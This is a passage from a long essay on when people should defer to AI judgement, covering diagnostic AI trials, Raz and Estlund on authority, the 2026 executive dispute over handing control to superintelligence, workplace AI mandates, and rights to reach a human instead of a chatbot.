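Owen's assistant has to ask him why he has been staying in, because only he can say. But whether a shadow on a lung scan is a tumour doesn't depend on what the patient wants, and an AI system may be better at judging that than the patient's doctor. If so, perhaps the doctor should adapt by learning to defer to the system.

### The case for giving way

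If an AI system is right more often than a doctor, the doctor will make more mistakes by insisting on their own judgement, and some patients will die as a result. A hospital wouldn't put up with a doctor who ignored blood tests because she trusted her own eye for anaemia. Pride in one's skill and a general feeling that people ought to be in charge are poor reasons to let someone die.

The gap in accuracy can be large. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases in a study published in *Science* in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI system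 decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what they ask for.

MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right, according to Park (2026) in the Korean news site inews24. Doctors got 22% right from memory and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, which were more typical, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

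However, all of these patients were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study didn't establish what would happen to real ones. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital to find out. Park also mentions an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the doctors were generalists, while hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams.

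*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), published in The Lancet, reports on about 106,000 women followed in a Swedish breast screening trial. The women were randomly assigned to have their X-rays read in one of two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other, software scored every X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. It sent most X-rays to one radiologist and the riskiest to two.

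Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, without raising more false alarms. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever make anyone ill, so a fall in cancers that appear between screenings would be better evidence of a benefit. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

Neither study tested doctors who had to obey an AI. Microsoft compared AI alone with doctors alone, and in Sweden radiologists still decided which women to call back. The best evidence from real patients therefore supports working with AI, which isn't quite the same as deferring to it.

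### Following someone who knows better

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz explains when people should let someone else's judgement replace their own. Normally, a person has authority over others if those others are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by deciding for themselves. For example, two neighbours who can't agree about a fence may take the dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator considers the same facts they did, and the arbitrator's decision replaces their own views. The neighbours would gain nothing from the arbitration if they each reopened the question afterwards.

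If an AI system finds more tumours than a doctor does, following it serves an aim the doctor already had, much as Graffiti served people who wanted to write down a phone number.

Raz holds that authority can vary from person to person. The government's view of which drugs are safe binds most people but may not bind an expert pharmacologist. TechCrunch's objection matters for the same reason. Microsoft's results may give a generalist good reason to defer on a very hard case, but they don't show that a specialist should.

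Doctors might hope to do better still by following the AI except when they feel sure it is wrong. Suppose an AI system reads 950 of 1,000 scans correctly and a doctor reads 900 correctly (these figures are invented). They disagree on 110 scans, and the AI is right on 80 of those.

| What the doctor does | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always goes by her own reading | 900 |
| Always follows the AI | 950 |
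| Overrules the AI on 30 scans and is right about 20 | 960 |
| Overrules the AI on 30 scans and is right about 10 | 940 |

A doctor who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on it by overruling it, but only if she is right more than half the time when she does. Feeling sure doesn't guarantee that she is. To find out, a hospital would have to record when its doctors overrule the AI and check what happened to the patients.

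Raz allows people to reject clear mistakes, but points out that a clear mistake may be small and a large one hard to see. If someone adds up a column of whole numbers and gets a fraction, anyone can see that the answer is wrong, but an answer that is off by thousands may look fine until somebody redoes the sum. Similarly, any doctor can reject an AI report that describes a lung the patient no longer has, but to find a tumour that the AI missed, she has to read the scan herself.

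Raz also makes an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Most of us would want to choose our own spouse even if an AI could choose a better one. Raz gives no complete list of such matters, so people can accept his account and still disagree about whether choosing a medical treatment is one of them.

The political philosopher David Estlund makes a different objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008), which is mainly about whether the wisest people should rule. Estlund accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know them better than others, but denies that this knowledge gives them the right to issue orders. His reply to them is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dinner guest who knows more about nutrition than everyone else at the table has no right to forbid the others to eat cheese.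 Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

### A doctor and a scan

A request that a doctor follow an AI's reading of a scan does well on both accounts, as long as there is good evidence for that kind of scan and that kind of doctor. Raz's exception hardly applies, because the patient has to live with the result, and a doctor's independence is valuable mainly when it helps patients. Estlund's question has a fairly ordinary answer too. The AI isn't the boss, but the hospital is, and it already tells doctors which tests to use. (How far an employer may go in requiring AI is a separate question.)

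Even so, reading a scan involves a choice about ends, because somebody has to decide how suspicious an X-ray must look before the clinic calls the woman back. A low threshold catches more cancers but frightens more healthy women, so the best threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer and how bad it is to raise a false alarm. The Swedish result is unusually convincing because the AI method found more cancers without raising more false alarms, so it looks better under almost any weighting of the two. If a system finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms, nobody can say it judges better without first deciding how to weigh them. That decision shouldn't be left to whoever happens to set up the software.

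### Finding mistakes once nobody is looking

In the third row of the table, the doctor improves on the AI, but only because she also reads the scans herself. A busy hospital may eventually ask why it pays her to read them when she nearly always accepts the AI's answer. If she stops, the hospital will make ten fewer correct decisions in every 1,000, which it may think is justified by the time she saves.

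A bigger loss is that the hospital no longer knows whether the AI still gets 950 right. That figure came from older scans, and a new scanner or a different mix of patients could bring it down to 880. The doctor would then do better on her own if she could still get 900 right after years of not reading scans. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that she could. On Raz's account, she should follow the AI only while it does better than she would, but this becomes harder to check the more completely doctors follow it.

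Patients' outcomes can sometimes take the place of checking. The Swedish researchers didn't need a radiologist to identify the cancers that screening had missed, because those cancers appeared later. But it can take years to find out this way. A hospital could learn sooner by choosing some scans at random and having doctors read them before seeing the AI's answer. Those patients would lose nothing, since the AI would still read their scans, and the doctors would get some practice. This would use some of the time that AI saves, but there should be enough, since the Swedish trial's interim results showed 44% less reading for radiologists.

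People's disagreement with an AI is less useful for finding its faults when the AI judges much better than they do. A generalist doctor who disagrees with the diagnostic system MAI-DxO about a very hard case is probably wrong, so the disagreement is only weak evidence of a fault in the system. The hospital would have to rely on later tests, operations and post-mortems to learn what the patient had.

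### A patient and a treatment

Asking people to adapt is a different request when the AI chooses a treatment than when it reads a scan. In an invented example, surgeons have removed a cancer from Victor's bowel, and an AI system recommends a drug to stop it coming back. The drug raises his chance of being alive in five years from 76% to 80%, but leaves one patient in ten with permanently numb fingers. Victor repairs clocks and can't imagine giving up that work.

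He should probably defer to the AI about the figures, because it knows more than he does about what the drug will do. If he refuses the drug because a video told him it never works, his choice rests on a mistake, and making the choice himself doesn't correct it. But whether a slightly better chance of living is worth the risk to his hands also depends on how much the clocks matter to him.

An AI that considered only survival would fail Raz's test, because it would ignore a reason that Victor already has. Its designers could fix this by having it ask him what he cares about. Suppose they do, and the AI becomes better than patients at predicting which treatment they will be glad they had. Raz's test then seems to favour following it, unless Victor's treatment falls under the exception.

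I think it does. Victor is deciding about his own body and about whether to remain someone who repairs clocks at some risk to his life. Even a perfect prediction of his later satisfaction may not determine what the AI should recommend, because he may come to terms with either choice. Thomas, likewise, might have approved of having his operation or of refusing it, depending on how his doctor described it.

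Many seriously ill people don't want to make such decisions, and ask their doctor to choose for them. Victor could ask an AI to do the same. He would still be using his own judgement about whom to trust, and he could change his mind before the treatment started. Asking him to accept the AI's choice because it is usually right is different. It assumes he can be wrong about how to weigh the options in the same way he can be wrong about a survival rate.

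### A public and its priorities

The third request is for a whole public to accept an AI's ranking of its priorities. Suppose a health service can spend £10 million on either a new unit for premature babies or hip replacements for 1,500 people. An AI system forecasts that the unit would save 12 lives a year and that the hip replacements would spare the patients years of pain (these figures are also invented). If its forecasts are better than the officials' own, the officials would be foolish to ignore them. But to rank the two plans, the system also has to weigh deaths against pain, and people disagree about how to do that.

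The public, unlike Victor, also has no single set of reasons for the AI to serve. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in a 2024 essay that AI systems in a future economy might hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He was very unsure about this, and added that the system could be derived from human values. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post about the idea, objects that it would turn AI systems into parents who reward or punish their human children. Deriving the system from human values doesn't fully answer the objection, because people's values conflict and somebody has to choose how to combine them.

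Estlund's point is strongest here. Even if the AI's ranking were the wisest available, a man who can't climb his own stairs could ask who gave it the right to put him second. When an elected government puts him second, he can at least campaign and vote against it. Estlund still thinks results matter, since tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally and nobody wants a government that works like that. Among the procedures people could reasonably accept, we should prefer those that tend to make better decisions, and good forecasts would help with that.

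Governments already delegate technical decisions while keeping control of the aims. In Britain, the government sets a target for inflation, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate that should meet it. The Bank knows far more about interest rates than voters do, but this doesn't entitle it to decide how much inflation the country should accept. A parliament could use AI in the same way. It would decide how much weight to give to deaths and to pain, and the system would work out the ranking.

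This division is imperfect, because the Bank's technical work includes some choices about ends. How fast it brings inflation down, for example, affects how many people lose their jobs. Many more such choices would be hidden in an AI ranking. Having the system produce several rankings, each showing its weights, would help because politicians would then have to choose between them in public.

### The dispute over superintelligence

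In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued about a far more ambitious request. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that a consensus had developed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority over to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. On this view, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else.

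This is the medical argument applied to society as a whole. Its supporters compare the handover to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's safety record is a good argument for letting a machine drive, but the passenger still chooses where to go.

Rival executives had already attacked the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called an offer in which AI cures cancer and people lose all control over the future "a terrible sales pitch" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, 2026).

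Amodei answered the Axios report the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination." According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he also compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a single ruler could decide things more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-government. This is close to Estlund's view.

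Amodei said the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task. He called the first "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). His examples of the second were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thought more automation was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives, but that companies might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its own successors with too little supervision.

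Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. In February he had said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. This can be consistent with his reply if he meant tasks such as reading a scan. Mills also reports his view that people will often "want to stay in charge" even when they would decide worse, which is very similar to Raz's exception.

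Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't match the one between means and ends. An AI that designs a cancer drug from start to finish has to decide how much numbness is acceptable for how much extra survival, and Victor might have decided differently. A government could also keep all its formal powers yet approve every AI ranking without reading it. To find out whether people still govern, we would have to check whether they set the aims and sometimes send the AI's work back.

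The executives may disagree less than they suggest. Amodei accused some unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Five days later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. If companies keep to that limit, it is more than a slogan. It might also help people check AI's judgments, since they have a better chance of finding mistakes in a system that isn't too far ahead of them.

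Some people in the industry expect humans to hand control to AI, though they don't want this to happen. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who opposes the idea, told an audience at Harvard that it has become a "silent consensus" because people think it is inevitable rather than good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying. Neither Raz nor Estlund would accept inevitability as a reason to obey AI. The prediction that AI will end up in charge isn't evidence that it would decide well, and it gives nobody the standing to put AI in charge.

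In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely directs a version of Estlund's question at AI companies. He argues that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for this and nobody would. Companies don't usually need a vote before they make something, but AI companies, unlike telephone companies, expect their products to make decisions for the people who use them. If Amodei is right that AI must answer to democratic processes, voters need a say while they can still reject what the companies are building.

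## Who may require people to use AI, and must they be able to refuse?

Many employers already require their staff to use AI. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) cites a November 2026 Washington Post report that some workplaces "are requiring employees to use a specific number of tokens" or to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models process, and companies count them to measure how much each person uses AI.

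Some Chinese companies have gone further. *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a Shenzhen internet company that wants AI to write more than 80% of its programmers' code and counts any shortfall against them in quarterly reviews. DingTalk, which makes office software, forbids staff to write documents or take notes without AI. Employees at other firms have passed off their own writing as AI's to get it approved.

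### Two hundred questions a month

In March 2025 a medical-device company in China gave about 5,000 staff an AI assistant, but only 14.8% of them used it in the first month. The company then set everyone a quota of at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine anyone who repeatedly missed it about 2% of average monthly pay. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the text of the queries.

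The quota did get people started. About 40% of the staff tried the assistant for the first time in the next two months. But 95% of those who used it stopped at 220 queries or fewer, and 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. Staff complained that the quota took too much time, and after three months headquarters halved it.

Branches adopted the lower quota at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. They estimate that the change cut queries by 30% and that about nine-tenths of the lost queries were repeats or off-task. The number of useful queries barely changed, and sales staff sold 7% more a month. Local managers decided when to switch, so the two groups of branches may have differed in other ways, but their sales had followed similar trends beforehand.

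The company was entitled to set a quota, but this one was a bad reason to make people adapt. It is close to what Winner called reverse adaptation, because staff who were supposed to sell medical devices spent part of each month writing questions for a computer. Employers can also lose enthusiasm for such targets quickly. According to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026), by June 2026 Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' AI use to save money, and Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard of its heaviest users.

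The HR company Remote made a request that is easier to defend. It told its roughly 2,000 employees to take a five-hour AI course in paid time, and warned that anyone who skipped it wouldn't be rated "meeting expectations" in their performance review. Everyone took it. Remote's chief executive, Job van der Voort, said that because the company now expected more of its staff, it should take responsibility for helping them meet that standard (Royle, 2026, *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI course*).

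That is a good argument. The course also does well on the conditions that Graffiti met: employees could see what the company wanted, the course took less than a day, and they can use what they learned in their next job. Van der Voort's other argument, that AI will run the world and people should get with the times, is much weaker. It resembles the message on the cards for pedestrians in Grand Rapids, that conditions had changed.

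The European Union's AI Act also makes training the company's job. Article 4 used to require companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. An amendment in force since July 2026 softened this. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They needn't guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level (AI Campus, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The duty is still binding, but a company can meet it by making a proper effort, and the article places no duty on employees.

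### Losing the boss's trust

Employees who do use AI may also suffer for it. In six studies published in The Leadership Quarterly, Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker examined how supervisors treat people who have used a chatbot. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 392 managers played a game for real money. The researchers paired each manager with a worker who had produced a social media post and reported how many minutes it took.

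Managers learned only whether detection software had classified the post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarised, without seeing the post itself. They then chose whether to accept the reported time or pay to check it. A manager earned $1.50 for accepting an honest report, $1.00 for checking a report, and nothing for accepting an exaggerated one.

Managers had a 68% chance of accepting a worker's report when the worker had written the post, 24% when AI had written it, and 11% when the worker had plagiarized it.

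Some of this distrust may be sensible. A chatbot can write a post in seconds, so a worker who used one has more room to exaggerate when claiming to have spent twenty minutes on it. But managers also gave AI users lower scores on ordinary questions about trust, and the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the workers seemed. Even managers who used AI themselves trusted AI users less. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that people also trusted others less after learning they had used AI in 13 other experiments with more than 5,000 participants.

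Workers may therefore be penalised whether they refuse AI or use it. At Remote, they would have missed out on a good review if they refused to learn about AI, while at a company without a clear policy, they may lose their manager's trust if they use it. Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that permission to use AI doesn't solve this. The penalty shrank to a level that could have been due to chance only when the organisation explicitly encouraged AI. An employer that expects staff to use AI should at least say so in writing and tell managers not to penalise them for it.

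### What a job contract covers

An employer doesn't have to be wiser than its staff to give them instructions. If Ruth, the insurance claims handler, asked Estlund's question about what makes the insurer boss, part of the answer would be that she signed a contract to handle claims largely in the insurer's way. The insurer can therefore tell her to look up policies with an AI assistant, as it could once have told her to stop using paper files, provided it trains her in paid time and pays for the software. Huxiu describes programmers at small Chinese firms who buy their own AI tokens for up to 1,000 yuan a month, which in effect means paying for their employer's equipment.

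The contract doesn't give the insurer control over what Ruth believes. Suppose the assistant drafts a letter rejecting a claim that she thinks is valid. Her manager may overrule her and sign the letter, but shouldn't make her present it as her own judgement. This is even clearer for a doctor, who owes patients an honest opinion under professional rules that the hospital didn't write and can't waive.

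Professional conscience doesn't justify every refusal, though. A radiologist might refuse on principle to use software like that in the Swedish trial, which found more cancers than the standard method. The hospital can fairly insist on the software or move the radiologist to other work, because using it doesn't require the radiologist to say anything false and refusing would harm patients. But if the radiologist uses it and disagrees about a particular X-ray, the hospital should let them record their disagreement.

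Ruth's contract doesn't cover her evenings either. The insurer can't reasonably make her practise with a chatbot at home, or let one read her private messages to learn how she writes. It also can't require her to be enthusiastic about AI, because that would be a demand on her values rather than her work, and it probably wouldn't succeed anyway. Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, said that simply mandating AI won't make people excited about it, according to the Post's article as quoted on Slashdot. A report he co-authored found that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and look for mindless ways to comply.

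### Does staying in a job count as agreeing?

The insurer might reply that Ruth is free to resign, and that by staying she accepts whatever it now requires. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume answered a similar argument, that people consent to a country's laws by remaining there. He said we might as well claim that a man carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

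Ruth is better off than the man on the ship, because she chose this job and could look for another. But suppose she has a mortgage and the nearest other insurer is two hours away. She also took the job fifteen years ago, when there was no AI assistant to accept or refuse.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a comparable situation in *Young, James and Webster v. United Kingdom* (1981). British Rail had agreed with its unions to employ only union members, and dismissed three men who wouldn't join. The court ruled for the men. It regarded the threat of losing one's livelihood as a very serious form of compulsion, and noted that they had started work before the rule existed.

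This doesn't give Ruth a right to refuse new software, since joining a union involves a person's beliefs in a way that looking up a policy doesn't. And if the cost of quitting made consent void, hardly any employment contract would be binding, because few people can afford to lose their jobs. It is better to ask whether the insurer needs her consent again. Her original agreement covers a change of software, but not cloning her voice so that an AI system can answer the phone as Ruth, and she hasn't agreed to that just by not resigning.

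When leaving a job is hard, employers can partly make up for it by giving staff a say. In Germany, a company whose employees have elected a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Many employees elsewhere have much less influence. Slashdot cites a survey by Gallup and Jobs for the Future in which more than half of employees said they had less say over new technology than they wanted. At the medical-device company, staff complaints led to the lower quota, and asking staff first might have prevented three months of pointless queries.

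### Fifteen minutes to reach a person

Customers have no contract that lets a shop decide how they work. They can usually switch to another shop, but this is less helpful once something has gone wrong. If a parcel goes missing, for example, the customer can only get a refund from the shop that sold it.

California has decided that large companies can't leave such customers with only a chatbot. In September 2026 the governor signed Assembly Bill (AB) 1609, which its author, Rick Chavez Zbur, called the Right to Human Customer Service Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide and protects customers whose account address is in California.

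During business hours, these customers must be able to ask for a person through an ordinary command or menu choice. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. After a person answers, the company must try not to keep them on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time, or an hour in total. It may not claim that a chatbot is human.

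The law has large gaps. It doesn't cover services that offer a free option, so someone locked out of a free social media account probably can't rely on it. It exempts credit-reporting agencies, customer service lines for other businesses, and phone and water services that comply with certain state rules. It also exempts hospitals when they communicate about care, appointments or bills. The hospital exemption is odd because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) lists healthcare among the subjects where getting stuck with a chatbot can be especially harmful.

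Enforcement may be weak too. Only public prosecutors, not customers, can sue under the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, which is very little for a company of this size unless prosecutors count many violations. A company that follows commercially reasonable standards also counts as having made a good-faith effort, so a customer who waits forty minutes on a busy day can't assume the company broke the law.

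### What Europe's "right to a human" covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) gives consumers the right to speak to a person instead of a chatbot, but only for financial services they buy at a distance, such as a loan they take out online. It doesn't cover someone with a missing parcel, although the Irish radio station Newstalk reported in July 2026 that new EU rules would soon give shoppers this right (Wilson, 2026, *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*).

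Under the EU directive, a consumer dealing with a chatbot or other automated tool can get help from a person before signing a contract, free of charge and during business hours. After signing, they can get it only in justified cases, such as renewing the contract or running into major difficulties, and only if this doesn't unduly burden the company. If another EU law has its own rules on explaining a product, as for mortgages, those rules apply instead. The directive has applied since June 2026, and Ireland signed its version into law on 3 July.

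The right is therefore stronger before the consumer signs a contract, when they can still go elsewhere, than afterwards. This makes some sense, because financial products are complicated and people may not know what to ask a chatbot. But a borrower who has lost their job and can't make the next payment probably needs a person more than someone comparing loans does. The borrower would have to hope the lender agrees their case is justified.

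### A right not to use it

Citizens are even less able to leave than customers, since nobody can choose a different tax office. *The Right Not to Use the Internet* (2025), a collection edited by the legal scholar Dariusz Kloza and colleagues, deals with an earlier version of this problem. Going online used to be optional but is now close to an obligation, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes because an office has closed its counter. The editors ask whether people should have a legal right to stay offline.

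One argument for a right to refuse AI is that freedoms usually include the freedom not to use them. The men at British Rail won their case because the freedom to join a union also protected people who didn't want to join one. Many people think access to the internet should be a right, and it would be strange if recognising that right led to a duty to go online.

The other main argument for a general right to refuse is that people avoid AI for many reasons. Some can't afford a device, and others want to keep their personal data private or have religious objections. Reasonable accommodation helps only people with a disability, and they usually have to disclose it. With a general right, nobody would have to convince a clerk that their reason is good enough.

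Both arguments apply to AI. But people generally know when they are using the internet, whereas a claimant who insists on a paper form may not know that software will score it. A right not to use AI therefore needs to come with some protection from decisions that AI makes about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions, including for decisions that a national law authorises.

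Neither right could be absolute. A tax office may use AI to look for fraud, and people who cheat on their taxes shouldn't be able to avoid detection by objecting to the software. Nor should anyone be able to refuse when refusing would mainly shift a burden or danger onto other people.

### Refusing an AI diagnosis

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in a 2020 paper, *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, that patients should be able to opt out of AI in their care. Their reasons were that doctors help patients work out what they want and act on it, that AI systems can be biased and their conclusions hard to trace, and that patients may reasonably worry about what AI will do to healthcare and society.

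The first is a good reason to keep a doctor involved, but it doesn't rule out AI. Victor, the clock repairer choosing a cancer treatment, could talk through the risk to his fingers with a doctor who got the figures from an AI system. The worry about bias supports refusal most clearly when developers have barely tested a system on people like the patient. But most patients can't find this out themselves, so hospitals would still have to test for bias. The third reason resembles a political objection, and it is less obvious that a hospital should pay for a patient to express it through their own treatment.

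What the hospital must do for patients who refuse AI depends on how strong their right to refuse is. If the right is weak, patients may refuse the AI but are not entitled to an alternative. This adds little to the ordinary rule that competent adults can refuse a medical test, and it is almost no help to someone with chest pain if every available diagnosis involves AI. A strong right requires the hospital to offer a diagnosis by a doctor who doesn't use AI.

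The Swedish breast screening trial suggests that the strong form of the right to refuse might not be expensive. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women. If two radiologists read every X-ray, the clinic needs 20,000 readings. If AI saves 44% of these, as the trial's interim results indicated, it needs 11,200. Each woman who refuses AI would still need two readings.

| Women who refuse AI | Readings needed | Increase over AI for everyone |
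|---|---|---|
| None | 11,200 | – |
| 500 (5%) | 11,640 | 4% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 15,600 | 39% |

If few women refuse, the clinic can respect their wishes. It would have to keep enough radiologists who can read X-rays well without AI, but it needs some of them anyway to check the software. The clinic should also tell these women that screening with AI found more cancers in the trial. If half the women refused, other patients would wait longer, and the clinic would have a stronger case for limiting the right to refuse.

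A woman who refuses AI screening risks mainly her own health. A nurse who refuses an AI reading of a chest X-ray for tuberculosis before starting work on a ward of premature babies also puts the babies at risk. The hospital shouldn't force the nurse to accept the AI reading, but it can keep the nurse off the ward until another reliable test comes back clear. Parents who refuse an AI diagnosis for their child also risk someone else's health, so a court might rightly overrule them if doctors had no good alternative.

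### Who pays for the person on the phone?

Human alternatives cost money. While California was debating AB 1609, a coalition led by the business group CalChamber (2026) warned that the bill would raise costs, put stress on employees and worsen service. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that an earlier version, with a five-minute limit, was too rigid. The final law is more flexible. The bill's supporters had interests too, since its sponsor was a union, the Communications Workers of America, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)*.

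The cost per call answered by staff can rise steeply as other people switch to AI. In an invented example, a bank employs 20 people to answer 400,000 calls a year, at a cost of £800,000, or £2 a call. A chatbot then takes over most of the calls, leaving 20,000. The bank still needs four people, because somebody has to be there even when nobody is calling. They cost £160,000, or £8 a call.

The bank should not charge callers the £8, because their calls take no more work than before, and they would be paying more only because the bank and its other customers had changed. Spread over all its customers, the cost is 16p each. The bank can also pay the remaining four staff out of the £640,000 a year it saves on staff, minus the price of the chatbot. This follows the rule from the street cases that whoever introduces a machine should pay for dealing with the people it can't handle.

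Some customers who ask for a person could probably use the chatbot well enough and just don't like it, and other customers might complain about subsidising them. But the bank can't identify them without questioning everyone who calls, including people who would have to disclose a disability or a debt. A wait of a few minutes will put off some of those who don't much mind using the chatbot. Customers who are happy with the chatbot now may also need a person when something unusual happens to them.

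This argument is weaker for a small firm. A shop with two employees may save very little by using a chatbot, and might have to close if somebody had to answer the phone all day. California's $500 million revenue threshold addresses this problem, though revenue is a crude measure of how much customers depend on a business, since a small company may be a village's only supplier of heating oil.

### When the alternative is too slow or too poor

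An organisation can offer an alternative that almost nobody can use. Suppose a welfare office lets people apply either through an AI assistant that replies the next day or at an in-person appointment five weeks away. Someone with no money for food will use the assistant, even if they have good reason to distrust it. The office has in effect required this claimant to use AI, even though it formally offers a choice.

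The human service has to be fast enough for the problem, but it doesn't have to be as fast as the AI, since no person can answer thousands of people within seconds at three in the morning. Waiting 15 minutes is fine if a parcel is missing, but it may be far too long for someone watching a thief empty their bank account. An appointment the next day would satisfy California's rule but would be useless to them.

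The person who answers also has to be able to help. AB 1609 guarantees access to a human being, but it doesn't require that person to be able to approve a refund or correct a mistake. Customers gain nothing by waiting for someone who can only repeat the chatbot's decision.

Workers may be officially allowed to refuse AI but unable to do so in practice. Ruth's insurer could let staff write their letters unaided, then set a target of forty letters a day that nobody could meet without AI drafts. To give them a real choice, it would base the target on how long a careful letter takes to write unaided, at least for claims that staff have good reason to handle themselves.

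Organisations have a financial reason to let the alternative get worse. When a bank cuts its phone staff, it saves money, the queue gets longer, and more customers give up and use the chatbot. The bank can then cite the falling number of calls as evidence that people prefer AI, much as the council cited Joan's survey answer. To tell whether they really do, we would need to know how many people asked for a person, how many hung up before reaching one, and how many of the rest got their problem solved. AB 1609 doesn't require companies to publish any of this, so prosecutors will probably have to rely on complaints, including from people who have given up on the phone queue.

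## What if everyone adapts and nobody decided it?

A customer who gives up on a bank's phone queue and uses the chatbot makes a sensible choice, but when many customers do this, the bank has a reason to cut its phone staff further. After a few years hardly anyone can reach a person, although no customer wanted that and perhaps nobody at the bank planned it. Asking for each person's consent doesn't prevent this kind of change, because everyone agrees to their own small part of it.

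### A hundred applicants and their letters

Suppose a hundred people are applying for similar jobs, and each can have an AI system polish their cover letter. The table uses invented figures to show how well an applicant does compared with a world where nobody uses AI.

| What the other applicants do | Applicant uses AI | Applicant doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else uses AI | 2 | 0 |
| Half of the others use it | 0.5 | −1.5 |
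| Everyone else uses it | −1 | −3 |

If only one applicant uses AI, that applicant gets a payoff of 2 because a polished cover letter stands out. Once everyone uses it, the letters look alike and employers learn little from them, so each applicant loses a way to show real interest in a job and gets −1. If only one applicant doesn't use it, that applicant gets −3 because an unpolished letter now looks careless.

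Using AI is better by 2 in every row, so it is the best choice for each applicant whatever the others do. But if they all use it, they each get −1 instead of the 0 they would get if nobody did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each applicant who uses AI gains 2 and leaves the other 99 worse off by 3 in total, or about 0.03 each, which none of them would notice.

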